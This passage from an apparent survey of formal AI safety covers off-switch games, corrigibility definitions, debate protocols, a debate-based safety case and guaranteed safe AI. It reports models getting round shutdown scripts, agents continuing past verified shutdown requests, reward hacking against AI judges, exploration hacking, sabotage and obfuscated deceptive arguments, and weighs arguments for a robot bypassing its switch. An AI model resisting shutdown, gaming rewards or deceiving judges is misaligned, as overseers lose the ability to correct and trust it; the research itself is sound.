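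Suppose U is either +10 or −20, and the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to +10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the bad action. If the human makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to the same error-prone human is worth 7.88, so acting is better.

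| Robot's choice | Value at 60% | Value at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.88 |

At 99 per cent confidence, the robot expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than it would gain from the human's knowledge, so it bypasses the switch. With these payoffs and this human, it does so whenever its confidence exceeds about 89 per cent.

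Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′ is the rate at which π rises with U, a rough measure of how rational the human is. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more rational human both favour deferring.

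A robot is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't secure deference by making a robot as uncertain as possible about U, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. The theorem also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

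This is a game in the game-theoretic sense, so the theorem covers only a robot that maximises the payoff the analyst gave it. The game has no set of adversaries to defend against and no hard problem that a disobedient robot would have to solve. An observer can see whether the robot bypassed the switch, but can't confirm by watching that it shares the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility is a difficult open problem.

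### A robot with the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a robot loses its incentive to defer if programmers make a mistake in its model of human preferences. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its payoff formula, so it values the −50 outcome at +54, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

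To this robot, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so nothing it learns from the human's orders can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The sign error and the bad outcome occur together in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes a loss of 2.5 to the human's expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so that payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives.

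Forcing the robot to obey the shutdown order solves this version of the problem. The human orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes sound robots shut down too, so they do nothing useful. A reward that matches what the robot would otherwise have received fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain.

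The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. The earlier numbers depend on the same assumption. If the robot is 99 per cent confident when the true probability is only 60 per cent, it bypasses the fallible human because it expects to get 9.7. It actually gets −2 on average, and would have got 3.2 by deferring.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such disobedience is desirable. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had argued that it is. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their argument, people make mistakes, so a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard against bad models. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks how well its model predicts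 the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on.

Carey replies that this check misses some errors. If the robot's model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot predicts the human's choices perfectly, stops obeying, and repeatedly takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down again.

In a more recent defence, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an emphatic request to stop is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and that an agent which cares about human preferences will take it seriously. Developers may fail to build agents that always do what people want, but agents that ignore such a warning would be much worse. This is a fair reply to the view that resistance to shutdown is inevitable. It doesn't answer Carey's example, in which the robot may interpret the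 evidence correctly but values the outcome wrongly.

Carey has the better case on off switches, since operators need one most when the rest of the design has failed. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the robot's beliefs and payoffs are wrong. The robot would also need a reason not to remove or avoid the module, which he leaves as an open problem.

### When human and machine know different things

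The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this version, the state of the world is random, and the human and the AI assistant each observe part of it. The assistant then acts, waits or shuts itself off, as before, and both players receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

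In one example, the assistant has code that would delete files on the human's computer. The human knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff for running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
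| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the human's policy stays the same and the average payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore does better to run old code without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its payoffs.

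The main theorem shows that always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and never deferring is optimal if the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, letting the human see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then stops asking about one of the two types of code. An assistant that can report everything it observes can always defer without loss, but if the channel is limited, adding a single message can make an assistant that always deferred almost never defer.

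These results assume a single round, a rational human who loses no payoff by giving feedback, and rules that both players know. In the model, bypassing the switch doesn't harm the human, because it raises the payoff the two players share. But an operator who sees an assistant act without asking can't tell whether it is following the best joint policy or has a sign error like the robot in Carey's example.

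### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define good shutdown behaviour by what a system does and what follows from it, without assuming that the system maximises any payoff. They use a close relative of the structural causal games from the previous section. The system makes a decision, the human may then request shutdown, the system makes a second decision, and it either shuts down or continues. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

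- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the system leaves the human in a position to request shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Without the caution condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, it could take over a service that would collapse if the system stopped, so a vigilant human would never ask it to shut down.

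Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable system has an expected payoff of at least 0 for the human. Caution guarantees that shutting down every time would have an expected payoff of at least 0. The vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the obedient system complies, so the result is at least as good on average as always shutting down.

Another theorem shows why obedience matters even for a system that already knows what people want. A chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite. It would shut down whenever it should, but it would not obey if the user's preferences changed and they simply wanted obedience. Carey and Everitt call a system non-obstructive if letting it run remains at least as good as shutdown after the human's preferences and requests change. They prove that a system is obedient and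 ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant.

The definition still permits some manipulation. A system could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, if the benefit outweighs the harm. Its conditions are also strict, because a single lapse in vigilance or obedience breaks the guarantee. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simpler definition that requires only that the agent eventually shuts down, but this allows the agent to resist for a time or influence the decision.

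Obedience is the easiest condition to test, since an observer can issue a request and see whether the system follows it. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because both depend on the human's true payoff. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, but they acknowledge that anyone who knew the true payoff could build a system that maximised it directly and would have little need for instructions.

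### Giving deference its own reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid specifying what people want. He first proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or reach catastrophic states that its reward wrongly counts as good. He then replaces the single reward with a weighted sum of five, in order of priority:

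1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. The task reward, which must lie between −B and B.

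The weights ensure that disobeying lowers the agent's total reward. Suppose they are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and B is 1. Acting without approval turns +10 into −10, a loss of 20. The other four rewards together can make up at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18, so the agent waits. Nayebi's main theorem for a single round states that, with suitable weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, keeps its impact low, and only then pursues the task. This holds regardless of how rational the human is or what each side knows, so it avoids the surprises that Garber and colleagues found.

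The agent defers only because the designer rewards it for deferring, which makes the theorem less impressive than it sounds. Rewarding deference is a legitimate way to build a machine, but the hard part becomes measuring honesty, impact and access to the switch. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful, and his guarantee of benefit assumes a human who is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense.

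Another theorem covers agents that have learned their rewards imperfectly. The probability that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the error in the learned rewards. Nayebi's summary calls this a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. Developers can measure an average error on test data, but they have no practical way to measure the largest error of a large neural network, as the work on altered inputs showed.

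The many-round version has an even stricter condition. Let γ be the value the agent puts on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, whatever weights the designer picks. An agent with such a low γ hardly plans ahead, so the condition excludes the forward-planning agents that people worry about.

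Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the agent, a kind of adversary that the other definitions lack. He shows that no program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. But he argues that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

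### Tests on trained systems

No one seems to have published a full test of a trained language model against any of these definitions. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) observes that neither the off-switch game nor Nayebi's work provides a tool for measuring a particular model's corrigibility. Nayebi suggests signals that developers could use for each of his five rewards, but his main text reports no experiments.

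Carissa Cullen and colleagues came closer in 2026 with a different formal property, which Thorstad describes. They trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring longer runs to shorter ones, and measured success with a score that is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each run length. The agents scored almost perfectly. But an agent that could triple its coins by running for longer would still choose the short run half the time, and Thorstad points out that there is no upper limit to how many coins it could give up this way. The score also measures whether agents are indifferent to run length, not whether they defer to a person.

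Other experiments test behaviour without a formal definition. In a study reported by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

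*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding agents. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the average rate of non-compliance was between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Some models confirmed the signature but carried on, often to finish their work.

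This is close to a test of Carey and Everitt's first condition, obedience, which allows no failures at all. It doesn't test vigilance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. They also recorded only the models' replies, and agreeing to stop doesn't prove that every process has stopped.

In a smaller experiment, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, and Qwen stopped for none. But without the check, Qwen also ignored 47.5 per cent of genuine requests on the same set of tasks, compared with 4 per cent for Gemini. The formal definitions assume that the order to stop comes from the human, so they leave out an outsider who forges it.

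## Debate and interactive proofs

An off switch helps only if operators know when to use it, and they may not know once a model does work they can't check. Theoretical computer scientists study a similar problem, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover that may be lying. AI safety researchers have adapted their methods, most prominently in debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge.

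### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The proof must be complete, meaning that honest provers succeed, and sound, meaning that cheating provers almost never do.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he always answers correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, so he has a one in two chance of being right in each round and about a one in a million chance (2⁻²⁰) of being right in all of twenty rounds.

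The woman doesn't need to know anything about the man's intelligence or motives, because neither would help him guess a hidden coin toss. This kind of soundness suits the problem of checking a more capable AI system because it covers provers of any ability, whereas most of the definitions in earlier sections limit the adversary's computing power or the changes it may make.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recall in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the method lets a verifier with limited time check any claim in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if it needs exponential time.

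### Models that prove their answers

If a task has an exact definition, a trained model can act as the prover. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum developed this idea in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024). The model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, is a simple example. Given 84 and 36, a model could answer 12 and give the equation 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides 84 − 2 × 36, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A wrong answer cannot pass both checks, whichever model produced it.

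Checking a model's proof of each answer protects the user on every input, whereas a score on test data only measures average performance. A badly trained model may often fail to find an acceptable proof, which makes it less useful but doesn't lead the user to accept a wrong answer.

Most work that people want from AI systems has no such verification program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a legal contract, which only human judgement can assess. They model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but cannot be inspected. The theorem about PSPACE is false in general for computations that consult an oracle. Verification becomes possible again if two provers compete. Competition may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover protocols for such computations.

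### Debate on a claim with 1,024 parts

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to lie, since both may give the same answer.

In one of their examples, the question is how many of the 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023 are prime. The answer is 172, but Alice claims 173. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check them all.

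1. Alice has to say how many primes each half contains. The true figures are 97 and 75. Hers must add up to 173, so at least one is false. She claims 97 and 76.
2. Bob disputes the second half, so Alice splits it again. The true figures are 38 and 37, and she claims 38 and 38.
3. Bob disputes the upper part, and they continue in the same way. After ten splits, the range contains one number.
4. That number is 1,001, and Alice's figures commit her to saying that it is prime. The judge finds that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so Bob wins.

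If Alice had answered 172 and given true figures throughout, she would have won no matter which halves Bob disputed. The judge does ten additions and tests one number. For a million numbers, the debate would need only twenty splits.

Debates on everyday questions would also follow a single line of argument. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither lists every advantage of both places. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this claim must be tested in each setting.

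They also prove that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. Any such problem can be restated as a question about a game: can Alice make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until a fast program outputs yes? If that program is the judge, Alice can win exactly when the answer to the problem is yes. Without debate, the same judge could solve only problems whose answers are easy to compute, or easy to check once someone supplies them.

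The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images, or 74.4 per cent when its opponent didn't have to name a digit in advance. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested whether a judge can cope with selective evidence, which is easier than coping with false statements.

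### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice because he knew how many primes each half contained. If he had chosen halves at random, he would have had a 1/1,024 chance of reaching the false claim about 1,001.

After trials with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error but splits into parts in which the error is very hard to find. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

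*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem of obfuscated arguments with an example about a very large number x, the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To find an interval that does, Bob would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. He knows that one of her claims is false but can't say which, so he loses.

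The difficulty that protects the liar in this debate protected the honest users of Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, which also relied on numbers built from two secret primes.

The debaters could avoid the problem by writing out every step of the argument for a person to check. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Researchers therefore want debaters to break an argument down only where they disagree, which makes obfuscation possible.

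### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describes debates in which one side writes out its full reasoning, despite the extra work. In the simplest version, Alice writes down all T steps, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a claim with 1,024 parts, Alice states all 1,024 and the judge still checks one. Bob can find any mistake by checking each step himself, so Alice can't hide a flaw in a part that neither of them can assess.

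The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge run in reasonable time. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. This adversary is closer than most in the field to the one people fear, an AI system that can compute more than anyone checking it.

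People don't always agree, so a second version treats each human judgement as a probability. Suppose Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She states that three-quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes that figure, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

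Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if each probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times ε, for some number K. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, but it can still be large. For K = 1, the protocol as written compares Alice's probability with the raters' to within 1/600 and, by its formula, needs about 20 million samples. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

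Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person could check the whole argument given enough time. After training, the protocol no longer uses human judges, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again lets debaters break arguments down, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw.

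1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains if they imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes rise each round.
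5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points, and Alice earns little. If she does the same in the next round, he is wrong by about 1 point. Alice has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong, whereas in the old protocol Bob lost if he couldn't locate the error.

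An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is too delicate, because Bob can express a little doubt about each of many subclaims. The guarantee therefore requires stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a claim is true only when all its parts are true, ρ equals the number of parts.

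Let d be the number of levels of subclaims. The main theorem makes two promises:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob.
- For every strategy that Alice might use, some Bob with moderately more computing power holds her average payoff to at most Pr[Alice is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small allowance.

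Telling the truth therefore receives a higher average reward than lying. The second guarantee doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The claim with 1,024 parts shows how much Alice's guaranteed payoff depends on stability. If every part must be right and she halves the claim ten times, ρ is 2 and her guaranteed payoff is only 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. This is no better than the 1/1,024 chance that Bob had when he picked halves at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs, in which one false step ruins the result, may need a different method, such as writing them in a form that a computer can check.

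Now suppose that each claim rests on a majority of nine subclaims, six of which support the right answer, and that there are five levels. Here ρ is 3, so an honest Alice can secure 1/729, whereas a guessing Bob would have a 1/59,049 chance of following a single error to the bottom. But the theorem's limit on Bob's computing contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With q = 9, this factor alone is about 134 million, far more than the 59,049 lowest-level claims in the argument. The theorem describes how Bob's computing grows for very large problems when q is small and fixed, and doesn't guarantee that debate reduces it at this size.

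The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The proof also concerns averages over many questions, so the outcome of a single debate doesn't show who was right. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers found and corrected. Rogaway reported similar errors in first attempts at cryptographic definitions.

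### Experiments with human and model judges

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), summarising earlier studies in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, report that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that the improvement hadn't carried over to settings where both had much the same information. Most of these studies used simple debates that hardly broke arguments down, so they didn't test the protocols in the theorems.

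*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a study in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19, many of them already holding strong views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Language models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the debates more accurately than the people did (78.5 per cent correct against 70.1 per cent).

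These comparisons may make consultancy look worse than it is. In two of the earlier studies that favoured debate, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) sets a harder standard called open consultancy, in which people consult a capable model without assigning it a side. In two studies with human judges, other forms of assistance did no better overall than open consultancy. According to the paper, no known published test had shown any oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

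Open consultancy is the right comparison for deciding how to use today's models. It is less suitable for judging safety, because a deceptive model wouldn't argue for the answer it rated most likely to be correct. Assigning the wrong side half the time imitates a deceptive model, though perhaps not one that would try hard to deceive.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.61 per cent, a statistically significant gain. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56 to 58.43 per cent, but the statistical test for this gave p = 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect.

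Weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way. This matters because Irving and colleagues planned to reduce the amount of human judging by training models to predict human verdicts and letting them judge most debates.

The format of the debate may also matter more when the judge is weak. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models resolve their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The paper suggests that weak judges can follow an agreement more easily than a contest between sophisticated arguments. Unlike debate, however, the method has no opponent whose job is to expose a lie.

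Other experiments use debate to produce the reward during training, as Irving and colleagues intended. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model called Alice trained on rewards from an AI judge. Without a critic, Alice learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced" in its answers.

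The experimenters then added a critic, Bob, and in some runs let Alice reply to him. With Alice's reply, a deliberately weakened judge started out nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with Bob's criticism alone. But the models still learned to exploit the weakened judge during training, and its verdicts became less reliable at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

These studies show that debate can help a judge, sometimes substantially, but none of the reported gains brings error rates close to the low levels that "soundness" suggests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between overseer and AI system, debate did best, but success in all four games fell as the system became stronger.

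### A safety case based on debate

In a safety case, developers give their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate.

They imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman agent for its own research. The main danger they examine is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if every debate finds it true. The argument needs four claims:

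1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

"Honest" here means correct, regardless of what the agent believes or intends. The fourth claim depends on the number of wrong actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions with a 1 per cent error rate, about ten will be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume that these are the ten most harmful actions available, so the company would have to show that sabotage takes considerably more than ten.

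Most of the other claims have gaps. An agent might avoid strategies that would earn more reward, to prevent training from reinforcing them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. There is also no proof that ordinary training would find the best strategies in a reasonable time.

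The second claim needs a proof that a short debate gives the same result as examining every possible argument and counterargument. Buhl and colleagues relied on the prover-estimator protocol for this before it was published, and the protocol's first theorem later needed correction. Their diagram leaves the evidence for stability blank. A dishonest debater might also give a word one meaning in one subclaim and another elsewhere. A judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate has no check for this.

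The third claim depends on retraining often enough to catch changes in behaviour. The fourth could fail if the agent spreads its sabotage over many papers, each slightly misleading but technically true, or finds a way to coordinate across resets.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They think its low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems, though a company might use a safer system of this kind to do alignment research. The sketch is still useful because it turns a general hope about debate into a list of things someone would have to prove or measure.

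*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, whose argument begins with how the company trains the agent.

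### When the judge is wrong

The debate theorems use the answer that people would reach if they examined every step as the standard of truth, but don't show that this answer is correct. Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates. But if judges consistently make the same mistake, training rewards the debater who agrees with them and punishes the one who tells the truth.

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so Bob may fail to correct a popular error even with a valid argument. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start and suggested using several judges, training them, or limiting debate to questions that people judge well. Buhl and colleagues add that debaters could block questions on which they expect people to be biased. The 2023 theorems allow judges to disagree with one another, but leave open whether debate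 still works if the judge answers some questions wrongly.

Models that prove their own answers have the same weakness, but in how the task is specified. Proof certificates for whole systems, which the next section covers, share this problem. Suppose the programmer of the greatest-common-divisor verifier forgot to check that the answer divides both numbers. For 84 and 36, a model could then answer 48 and support it with the true equation 48 = 84 − 36. The verifier would accept this wrong answer, and its soundness proof would still be valid for the task the programmer wrote down.

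This missing check is easy to notice because "greatest common divisor" has an agreed definition. Experimenters can test human judges for errors in mathematics and other fields with known answers. Buhl and colleagues warn that judges who do well on these tests may still be wrong about questions without known answers, where developers most need debate.

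## Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that a model's answer is correct doesn't show that acting on the answer is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proving limits on how an AI system can affect the world. They use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of designs that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will cause a certain kind of harm with probability at most one in a million.

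Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate, but only in similar conditions, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

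### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces the guarantee.

The definition also requires that the specification express risk limits, ideally ones that society has chosen by collective deliberation, and that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the world model should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

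In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

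The definition covers very different projects. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model contains little more than limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In another example, a "climate agent" proposes ways to engineer the climate. Its specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, and its world model has to predict how the climate responds to each intervention.

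Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Such a check can certify that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's label, but it can't verify that a system follows a rule against injuring people, because whether an action injures someone depends on the surroundings.

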